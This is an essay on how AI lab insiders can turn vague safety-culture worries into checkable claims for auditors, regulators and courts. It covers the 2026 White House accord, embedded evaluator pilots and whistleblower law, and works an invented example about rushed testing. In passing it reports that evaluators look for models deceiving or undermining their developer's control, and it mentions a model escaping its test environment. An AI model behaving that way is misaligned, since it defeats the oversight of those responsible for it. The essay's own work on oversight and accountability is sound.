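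On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of safety controls:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways;
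- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories set no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

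An auditor hired in December could therefore start a month before the company must have the minimum standards in place. Until then, the auditor could use the company's existing safety framework as a criterion. The delay could be useful if the auditor persuades the company to write standards that somebody can check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will find it harder to criticize them later.

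Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the Accord's signatories had not defined who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that had designed the controls being audited, or agree with an auditor on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check the claim about missing definitions by reading the two-page Accord.

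In Mascellino's account, the auditor has to assess controls that concern what models can do and how they behave, not the company's culture. But an auditor could examine a good deal of the culture while doing that work. A control may fail because the person responsible for it lacks the authority to use it, which is a kind of deficiency that financial auditors report. And since the companies have promised to fix the problems they identify, an auditor could reasonably ask how long known problems have gone unfixed. At the Commonwealth Bank, the length of time that known problems had gone unfixed was the best evidence of complacency.

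An insider who thinks a company spends too little on safety, or that its leaders care too much about beating a rival, will find it harder to fit the concern into the Accord. An auditor would need a broader agreement with the company to look into either concern.

### The evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It wants outsiders to assess its "safety practices" as well as its models, which is the closest either company's announcement comes to including culture. Anthropic says some information, such as details of its computing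 power, is too commercially sensitive to publish, so it is giving evaluators deep access instead. If METR can see how Anthropic divides its computing power, it could check a complaint like Jan Leike's about the Superalignment team without publishing the figures.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organizations are to evaluate the alignment of models, the safeguards and the monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. The team will examine training, evaluations and the use of models inside OpenAI.

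NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of what the company had promised. Sam Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought highly of the four organizations but agreed that OpenAI had not kept this pledge. Mowshowitz also found it plausible that the programme met OpenAI's commitments under the Accord, as the company claimed. If so, a company can honour the Accord without letting anyone examine its culture.

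Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one of these projects in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company tests its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will see the written reasoning of several models, transcripts of earlier tests and some safety documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms do not mention meeting minutes, staffing or launch schedules. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry and the Boeing panel had much broader access to documents and staff.

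Some of the terms protect Transluce's independence. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It controls what goes into its report and can take disputes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete findings. Other terms favour OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the published report.

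Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this is the restriction most likely to mislead outsiders. Its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they found that it behaved dangerously, the board's committee would learn of this but the public would not, at least from Transluce's report. A reassuring report on released models therefore should not reassure readers about the company as a whole.

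Transluce has partly dealt with this by promising to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can also publicly explain the limits of its work. Readers will at least know roughly what the evaluators could not see.

### What an insider could usefully tell an auditor

Insiders help these auditors most when they turn a general belief into a claim about something the auditors are allowed to examine. "The leadership doesn't take safety seriously" is outside the scope of the Accord. If the insider adds that alerts from a monitoring system go to a channel that nobody watches at weekends, an auditor assessing whether the controls work would have to investigate. The auditor could compare the time of each weekend alert with the time of the first response. The insider should also say what the auditor would find in the records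 if the concern were mistaken, for example that somebody answered nearly every alert within an hour.

Insiders can also warn auditors about abstraction errors. They may know that staff use a different version of a model from the one being tested, or that one team is exempt from the usual checks. An auditor who spends six weeks at a company may not discover these facts without help, and they may be missing from the documents the company provides. A list of all recent launches would also help, because the auditor could then choose some at random.

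It matters a great deal who chooses the people an auditor interviews. Suppose that 30 percent of staff at a careless company have seen colleagues skip a safety test, compared with 2 percent at a careful one, and that everyone answers honestly. An auditor interviews ten people chosen at random, and none of them has seen it happen. The chance of this is

$$0.70^{10} \approx 0.03 \quad \text{at the careless company, and} \quad 0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \quad \text{at the careful one.}$$

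The result is therefore about 29 times as likely at the careful company, so it is strong reassurance. But if managers choose ten people who they know have seen nothing, the auditor will get the same result at either company and learn nothing. An employee can tell the auditor how managers chose the interviewees, whether they coached them and whether a company lawyer will be in the room. These details are often easy to check, and they affect how much weight all the other interviews deserve.

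Insiders should speak early, because auditors agree on much of the scope before they start and have little time to change it. An insider who knows a particular log exists can suggest the auditor ask for it. In a project like Transluce's, this helps even if the company refuses, since the public will learn of the refusal. A specific request is also harder to turn down without explanation than a general request for more access.

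Speaking to an evaluator the company has invited is probably less risky than speaking to a journalist, but it may not be safe. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn said the company was punishing them partly for working with outside researchers, which it denied. OpenAI's published protocols for the assessments include a section on discussions with employees. Before sharing anything confidential, an employee should get written confirmation of which evaluators staff may speak to and about which subjects. If the company won't give it, the auditor should know, because that would be a reason to trust the interviews less.

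## When the law treats a general concern as a protected disclosure

Anyone who takes a concern to an evaluator, a regulator or a journalist risks dismissal or a lawsuit, and whistleblower laws remove only part of that risk. These laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. If a report doesn't qualify, the employer can often fire the person who made it, even if it was true.

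Whistleblower laws commonly protect employees who report a belief that their employer broke the law, or that its activities create what several American statutes call a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The belief usually has to be reasonable, but it need not be correct. For federal employees, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could have reached the same conclusion. Outsiders need much more than that before accepting a concern as true, so legal protection gives them little reason to think a statement is accurate.

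A general concern can miss both triggers for legal protection. A claim such as "The leaders care more about beating their rivals than about safety" doesn't identify a broken law, and few laws govern how an AI company sets its priorities. It also doesn't identify a particular danger, because a listener can't tell what would go wrong or when. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained about the first problem. American judges have dealt with the second, most usefully in a case about thinly staffed police patrols.

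### The police chief who complained about staffing

Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, a federal force that patrols parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers told a Washington Post reporter that she had too few officers and that this put the public at risk. Three days after the article appeared, her superiors placed her on leave, and in July 2004 the Interior Department fired her on six charges of misconduct.

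The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled against Chambers in 2006, calling the case a "classic policy disagreement". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The board had used the test for gross mismanagement, which protects criticism of a lawful policy only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. The court held that disclosures about dangers to the public need a separate test, because someone who disagrees with a budget may also be revealing a danger that the budget creates.

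They did not want every complaint about money to qualify, since almost any decision about police spending affects safety. They quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment gets no protection. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate does. For cases in between, the judges named three factors:

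- how likely the harm is;
- when it may occur, with the near future counting for much more than the distant future;
- how serious the consequences would be.

The danger must be both substantial and specific. The first two factors help determine whether it is specific, and the third whether it is substantial.

After the board again ruled against Chambers, the case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the judges applied the factors to the statements the Post had attributed to her. The two board members who had just considered the case had disagreed about some of those statements.

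| What Chambers told the Post | The two board members, 2009 | The court, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four | Split | Protected |
| There were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces | Split | Not decided |
| Twenty unarmed guards would soon start work around the monuments | Not protected | Not decided |
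| She had asked for $8 million more for the next year | Not considered a safety disclosure | Not protected |

The protected statement identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. Chambers also had the expertise to connect the cause with the harm, and her supervisor had acknowledged that a change in highway staffing could affect traffic safety. The budget request in the same complaint revealed no danger by itself. The statement about green spaces came closest to a general concern. Two officials disagreed about whether it qualified under the same law, so an employee deciding whether to speak can hardly be expected to predict the answer.

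In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel Chambers's removal. Three charges of misconduct still stood, including the one about the budget request. But the department had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the protected statement, and it could not. Two of the three charges concerned events before she spoke to the Post, and the department had not disciplined her for them until afterwards. JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reported that she was to return within 20 days, with back pay. By then she had been out of the job for six and a half years.

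Chambers's legal protection depended on whether her belief that the force was understaffed was reasonable in 2003, not on whether she could prove it. There is later, good evidence that she was right. According to PEER, the advocacy group that represented her, the department's own inspector general reported in 2008 that staffing and funding were still inadequate.

### What the factors mean for a concern about culture

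Complaints about an organization's general competence can qualify as protected disclosures if they are detailed enough. In an earlier case, which the judges cited in 2010, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to transfer safety management to people without suitable education or experience. The court allowed the claim to proceed because the employee had described the risks in detail. David Robinson raised a similar concern when he said he knew of no colleagues at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety, but he was describing a whole company rather than objecting to a specific decision about dangerous work.

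Several small failings can also qualify together as a specific and substantial danger. In a case brought by Wadhwa, a medical professional, the Merit Systems Protection Board considered a long list of security problems at a hospital. The administrative judge had found the danger specific because Wadhwa plausibly linked the problems to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened staff. The board added that possible injury to staff made the danger substantial. An employee of an AI company could likewise link a list of skipped checks to a known incident in which a model escaped its test environment.

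The factors are least suited to unprecedented catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practice at an AI company creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

$$0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

That is far more than a few extra crashes on a parkway. But the court wrote that the law should not protect a report of a danger that would cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and it did not say that enormous consequences could make up for a low probability. A judge might therefore protect the report about the parkway but not the one about the AI company. The AI employee would have a better chance of protection by reporting a more immediate and likely harm from the same practice, such as another attack on an outside company.

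### The laws that cover AI workers in late 2026

Chambers won under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that private-sector workers have no general federal protection, although Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. AI workers therefore depend mostly on state law, especially in California, where most of the leading companies are based.

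| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | All employees in California | A violation of any law or regulation |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers |
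| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mainly sets duties for companies | An insider could report a company for neglecting those duties |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | Protection due to start in August 2026 | Workers whose contracts are under EU law | A violation of the AI Act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | AI employees | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger |

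Section 1102.5 protects the most people, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law. They can report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section does not protect someone who thinks a company is dangerous but law-abiding.

SB 53 was meant to fill that gap but fills only a small part of it. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The Institute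 for Law & AI pointed out that the list in a draft of the bill left out models that are extremely good at helping terrorists with conventional explosives, and the final list leaves them out too.

The definition of a covered employee excludes many useful witnesses. Robinson, who oversaw safety reports, would probably have qualified, but a product engineer who saw a colleague skip a test might not. The draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law refers only to employees. Covered employees may take their information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with authority to act on it. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients.

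Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed this part of the law but criticized others. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

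This channel could produce the kind of evidence that made the Commonwealth Bank inquiry convincing. If an employee reports that nobody monitors certain tests, then receives six monthly updates with no change, the dates show how long the company knew and did nothing. The quarterly reports show that the directors knew too. But members of a small team may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report.

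If a company punishes a covered employee for a disclosure, SB 53 divides the burden of proof much as in Chambers's case. The employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The company's burden matters because companies usually give another reason for the punishment. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but under a rule like SB 53's, a company would need strong evidence for such a reason.

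From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports it has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public-records law. If the summary shows how many reports investigators confirmed, researchers will be able to judge how often AI insiders are right much better than they can from famous cases.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The Act resembles California's SB 53 but is stricter in places. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Kodama and Chen's guide for AI company staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). A fixed deadline helps an insider because a late report is easy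 to prove. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's general whistleblower protection, unlike most states', is not limited to reports of lawbreaking. Illinois also protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger.

The European rules come closest to holding companies accountable for their culture. Kodama and Chen explain that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and give them appropriate resources. They also promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if those people have reasonable grounds to believe it. Jan Leike's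 complaint about computing power would fit the promise on resources, although what counts as "appropriate" is very open to dispute. The code is more precise about haste. It recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release, which an insider could check from the dates.

The European AI Office, which supervises these companies, has an online tool for whistleblowers. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the EU's legal protection against retaliation would cover reports under the AI Act from August, when enforcement of the code would also begin. The protection applies only to workers whose contracts are under EU law, so it will not help most staff in San Francisco.

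Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but this does not mean they adopted the amendment.

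Congress could also weaken workers' existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Unless lawmakers exempt whistleblower rules, California employees might lose SB 53's protections before they have a federal replacement.

### Turning a concern about priorities into a claim of deception

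An insider may not need to prove a danger if the company has broken a public promise. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and makes failing to follow them a violation. Kodama and Chen point out that any employee in California who has reasonable cause to believe a developer has violated state law in this way can report it under section 1102.5, including the product engineer whom SB 53's own whistleblower clause may leave out.

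Suppose a company's framework promises that a safety team will review every model before launch. The concern that "safety always loses to the schedule" is diffuse, but an official can check the claim that three of the last eight launches went without the promised review by comparing the review and launch dates. Someone in Robinson's old job would be well placed to notice such a gap.

The company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. An insider's case is therefore much stronger with evidence of what the people responsible knew, such as an e-mail that warned them of the error before they published the statement. SB 53 does not cover statements made before 2026, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team.

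A claim of deception, like an audit, needs a definite promise. OpenAI's statement that it pauses training "when we need to slow down" would be almost impossible to prove false, because the company decides when it needs to. A company also does not deceive anyone by openly doing what its critics think is reckless, so Robinson's objection to iterative deployment could not support a claim of deception.

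### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against deceptive statements about any product. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that it planned to make executives testify. An agency with both the marketing and the internal records can compare what a company told its customers with what it did.

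CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would not discuss the inquiry, which began in the summer. The subpoenas are poor evidence that either company deceived anyone. The FTC sent them after a series of well-publicized incidents, when, according to Curi, the administration wanted to appear firm with AI companies. It might well have sent the same demands to two honest companies. The documents could also clear them, for instance by showing that their safeguards matched what they had advertised.

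The inquiry is useful to an insider mainly because an agency with legal power is already collecting records. An employee could point the FTC to the right ones, as with an auditor. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation. But the FTC looks for harm to consumers, and a customer choosing a chatbot may never have heard of a company's promise about the security of unreleased models. California's rule on misleading statements may therefore suit such a promise better.

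### Confidentiality duties

Protection from dismissal doesn't necessarily protect an employee from a lawsuit. AI companies require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and wrongfully disclosing a trade secret is illegal under state and federal law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

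A claim about a broken promise also has a legal advantage, because it concerns a suspected violation. An employee might be sued for disclosing launch records to illustrate a hurried culture, but not for giving the same records confidentially to California's attorney general as evidence that the company had violated its framework. SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. Confidentiality agreements may still discourage employees from speaking up, since few want to test in court whether a clause is enforceable.

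The choice of recipient can matter as much as the information. In October 2026, OpenAI told CBS News that the three safety researchers it had fired had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers call this reason a pretext. Washenko reported the allegation that they had shared the information with an outside AI safety group (*OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026).

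The researchers may have been trying to warn people about a real danger, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 names an outside safety group as a recipient of protected disclosures. A report of the same danger to the attorney general might have been protected. Or the information may have had nothing to do with danger, and OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to protect it. The two sides' public statements don't settle this, so we can't infer much from the firings about whether the researchers' concerns were sound.

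Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before reporting anything, inside or outside the company, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer a free first consultation. A lawyer can also help an employee describe a record precisely enough for an agency to demand it, so the employee doesn't have to copy it.

### How specific the law should require a danger to be

Supporters of a specific-danger test can argue that it filters out grievances, because an employee who has to name a harm and its cause will find it harder to present a lost argument over resources as a threat to the public. The test also limits which secrets people can disclose. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's methods by hiring its staff, and published details of a dangerous ability could help criminals copy it. Judges also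 have decades of practice with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", although Chambers's case shows that their decisions are still not easy to predict.

A broader test would help because the people who see a problem first often can't yet say what harm it will cause. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who warned the government in advance that an OpenAI model might break out of its tests and reach Hugging Face. They regard "substantial and specific" as broad enough, but some rules omit "specific". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite a federal law that protects railway workers who report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, and a Colorado bill about any "substantial risk" from AI. A worker who believed that constant haste was making tests unreliable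 would have a better chance of protection under either wording.

Bullock and Arnold also oppose making protection depend on whether a company broke its own policy. Companies with strong policies would then face more whistleblowers than companies with weak ones, which would discourage companies from writing strong policies. That is a good reason to keep a danger test even where broken promises are already illegal.

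Which test uncovers more real dangers depends partly on how many reports an agency can investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 insiders know of a serious danger and 300 have only a grievance. Under a narrow test, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second come forward. Under a broad test, 90 and 200 do. If the agency can investigate 60 reports, it finds all 40 dangers under the narrow test. Under the broad test it has to choose 60 of 290, and if it chooses at random it finds about

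$$60 \times \frac{90}{290} \approx 19$$

The broad test does better only if the agency can investigate at least about 130 reports, or can tell from a quick reading which ones are promising. If it had enough staff to investigate all 290 reports, the agency would find 90 dangers.

Lawmakers can protect secrets by restricting who receives a report, so they do not need a narrow test of what it may be about. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a law could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can keep them secure. Employees could then describe a general pattern of haste without publishing anything a rival could use. But they would depend on that office, and if it ignored them, they would have no protected way to tell the public.

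## One concern tested against the three standards

Suppose an employee at an AI company believes that safety testing is being rushed. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Robinson, that the sprint from launch to launch at OpenAI left too little room for care. The company in this example and all figures about it are invented. The employee works on the testing team, knows of no accident and has no memo telling anyone to skip a test.

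The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which under an earlier name warned about NASA's safety organization in 1990, sets the rules for auditing American government programmes. Auditors who follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* build a finding from four parts:

- the criterion, which is what ought to be happening;
- the condition, which is what is happening;
- the cause, which is whatever accounts for the difference;
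- the effect, which is the actual or potential consequence of the difference.

A finding needs only the parts that answer the auditors' original question, which may not be all four. The employee can therefore show that the company is breaking a promise without first proving why.

### The criterion

In its published safety framework, the company promises to finish all planned safety tests before deciding to release a model. Exceptions need a senior manager's written approval. The employee uses this promise as the criterion. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the same standards, lets auditors use a programme's own stated goals in this way. The company can't easily reject its own standard, whereas it could dismiss the employee's opinion about how much testing is enough.

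"Exceptional" is vague, so one of these approvals, which staff call waivers, would prove nothing. But waivers for most releases would be hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of the word. The employee also saves the version of the framework in force at each release, in case the company later changes it.

If the company had promised nothing definite, the employee could use an outside benchmark, which GAO also accepts. For example, the European code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model. This criterion would be weaker if the company had never signed the code.

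### The condition

The employee lists every release from the past two years, including those nobody argued about. In January of the second year, the company began setting launch dates months in advance. The employee e-mailed a colleague at the time, predicting that this would leave less time for testing, so January is the natural dividing line between releases 1 to 6 and releases 7 to 12.

All the figures in this table are invented. An objection counts as answered if a manager's reply addressed the danger and not only the deadline.

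| Release | Size | Days of testing planned | Days completed | Waiver | Objections logged | Objections answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | 20 | 20 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Minor | 20 | 20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Major | 25 | 25 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Major | 20 | 14 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Major | 20 | 20 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Minor | 15 | 15 | No | 0 | 0 |
| **1 to 6** | | **120** | **114** | **1 of 6** | **6** | **5** |
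| 7 | Major | 20 | 12 | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | Minor | 20 | 11 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Minor | 15 | 15 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Minor | 20 | 13 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 11 | Major | 25 | 14 | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | Major | 20 | 10 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| **7 to 12** | | **120** | **75** | **5 of 6** | **16** | **4** |

Waivers became much more common after January, but 12 releases are not many, and chance might explain the difference. There are 924 ways to distribute six waivers among 12 releases. In 37 of them, at least five waivers fall in the later half:

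$$\frac{\binom{6}{5}\binom{6}{1}+\binom{6}{6}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{12}{6}}=\frac{36+1}{924}\approx 0.04$$

Statisticians call this a one-sided Fisher exact test. It counts only increases, which is fair here because the employee had predicted an increase. The prediction also justifies using January as the dividing line. Someone who instead tried every possible dividing line and reported the most striking one would get a result at least this strong in 66 of the 924 arrangements, or about 7 percent.

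The 0.04 is not the probability that the concern is mistaken. For a likelihood ratio, an outsider has to compare two definite possibilities. Suppose the chance of a waiver either rose from a quarter to three-quarters in January or was a half throughout. Ten of the 12 releases fit the increase and two (releases 4 and 9) don't, so the ratio is

$$\frac{(3/4)^{10}(1/4)^2}{(1/2)^{12}}\approx 14$$

This ratio is strong evidence that waivers became more common, but it is somewhat generous because the guesses of a quarter and three-quarters are close to what happened. It also assumes that managers decided on each waiver separately. If one manager granted all five later waivers during a single staff shortage, the ratio should be much lower.

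The number of objections also rose, from six to 16, which may mean that testing is getting worse or that staff feel freer to speak. The share that managers answered is more useful, and it fell from five in six to four in 16. Because some replies are hard to classify, the employee should ask a colleague to sort them without knowing which release each one concerned.

### Rival explanations

The company could accept these numbers and still deny that anyone was rushed, and it might argue that automated tests take less time. If that were the whole explanation, staff would have run as many tests as before and finished early. Suppose that each plan listed 40 tests, or 240 for each half of the table, and that staff ran 234 before January and 186 afterwards. In that case staff skipped more tests after January, but automation may still explain some of the missing days. The average test took 0.49 days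 before January and 0.40 days after it. At the later pace, all 240 tests would have taken about 97 days. Quicker tests would therefore account for about 23 of the 45 days missing from the plan, and skipped tests for about 22.

That calculation assumes the skipped tests were typical. If staff skipped the slowest ones, the average would have fallen even without automation. The employee can check this by comparing how long the same test took before and after January.

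Another possible reply is that the later releases were minor and needed less testing. The company labelled each release as major or minor when it came out, so the employee can compare like with like. Among major releases, waivers rose from one in four to three in three. Among minor ones, they rose from none in two to two in three. If waivers had fallen at random within each group, the chance of such a lopsided result in both would be

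$$\frac{4}{35}\times\frac{3}{10}\approx 0.03$$

So the size of the releases doesn't explain the change.

The waiver rule might also have changed. If managers used to allow shortfalls by word of mouth and began to write them down in January, recorded waivers would have become more common even if testing stayed the same. The employee can address this by checking whether staff completed the planned days of testing for every release, regardless of waivers. Only release 4 fell short before January, so unwritten waivers were not hiding other shortfalls. This check depends on accurate day counts for the earlier releases, which should come from the testing system's automatic logs and not from anyone's memory.

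### The cause and the effect

After ruling out these explanations, the employee still has to connect the skipped tests with haste. GAO suggests that auditors ask whether the evidence makes a "reasonable and convincing argument" that the stated cause is the key factor. Suppose four of the five later waiver forms cite the launch date as the reason and the fifth cites a broken server. Suppose also that release 9, the only later one with complete testing, was the only one whose launch was delayed, because a customer had asked for more time. One release can't prove much, but the employee would expect this pattern if deadlines were the cause.

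The records also show that the manager who approves waivers is responsible for meeting the launch date. An auditor would call this a control deficiency in the design of the rule, even if the manager is conscientious. The employee can report it without making any claim about culture.

The employee also doesn't have to predict a disaster to describe the effect. Graduate School USA's *Steps in Problem Analysis for Auditors* includes an invented case in which army staff buy body armour without the tests that army policy requires. The effect is that the army has no assurance that the armour will protect soldiers, whether or not any of it is faulty. Similarly, the AI company has released five models without the assurance it promised.

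The employee can also make a rough estimate of what the company missed. Suppose that the 234 tests before January found nine serious faults, which staff fixed before release. If the 54 tests that staff skipped after January would have found faults at the same rate, they would have found about two. The chance that they would have found at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{9}{234}\right)^{54}\approx 0.88$$

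This figure is too high if staff sensibly skipped the tests they considered least useful. The company could check by running the 54 tests now. If the tests found nothing, that would favour the view that they were redundant, rather than typical, by about 8 to 1.

The employee can now replace "safety testing is being rushed" with a checkable statement: "Since January the company has released five of its six models without finishing the planned tests, though it promises to finish them in all but exceptional cases. Four of the five waivers give the launch date as the reason. Nobody has established whether the 54 skipped tests would have found serious faults."

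### What the employee should disclose against the concern

GAO expects auditors to report the limits of their evidence and any refusal to let them see records. It also warns against adjectives that imply criticism the evidence doesn't support. The employee should therefore leave out words like "reckless" and include the facts that favour the company:

- staff ran every test for release 9, and a manager granted a waiver for release 4 long before the new launch schedule;
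- quicker tests may explain about half of the missing days;
- the employee knows of no harm that a skipped test would have prevented;
- the employee wrote seven of the 16 later objections and had quarrelled with the manager who granted the waivers.

Any measures that the employee examined and dropped belong in the file too. Suppose the employee looked at ten unrelated measures, such as staff turnover and overtime, and reported only the waivers. Even if nothing had changed at the company, the chance that at least one of the ten would reach the 0.04 level is

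$$1-0.96^{10}\approx 0.34$$

The company will probably find most of these facts anyway. If it mentions them first, readers will wonder what else the employee left out.

### How each standard would judge the file

A safety-culture assessor would treat the file as a promising start, but one person collected the records from a single team, and culture belongs to a whole organization. The assessor would want a second method and a wider sample, such as confidential interviews with randomly chosen staff from several teams. Survey answers can reflect morale as much as safety, so the assessor might ask each person to describe the last time a deadline affected a safety check.

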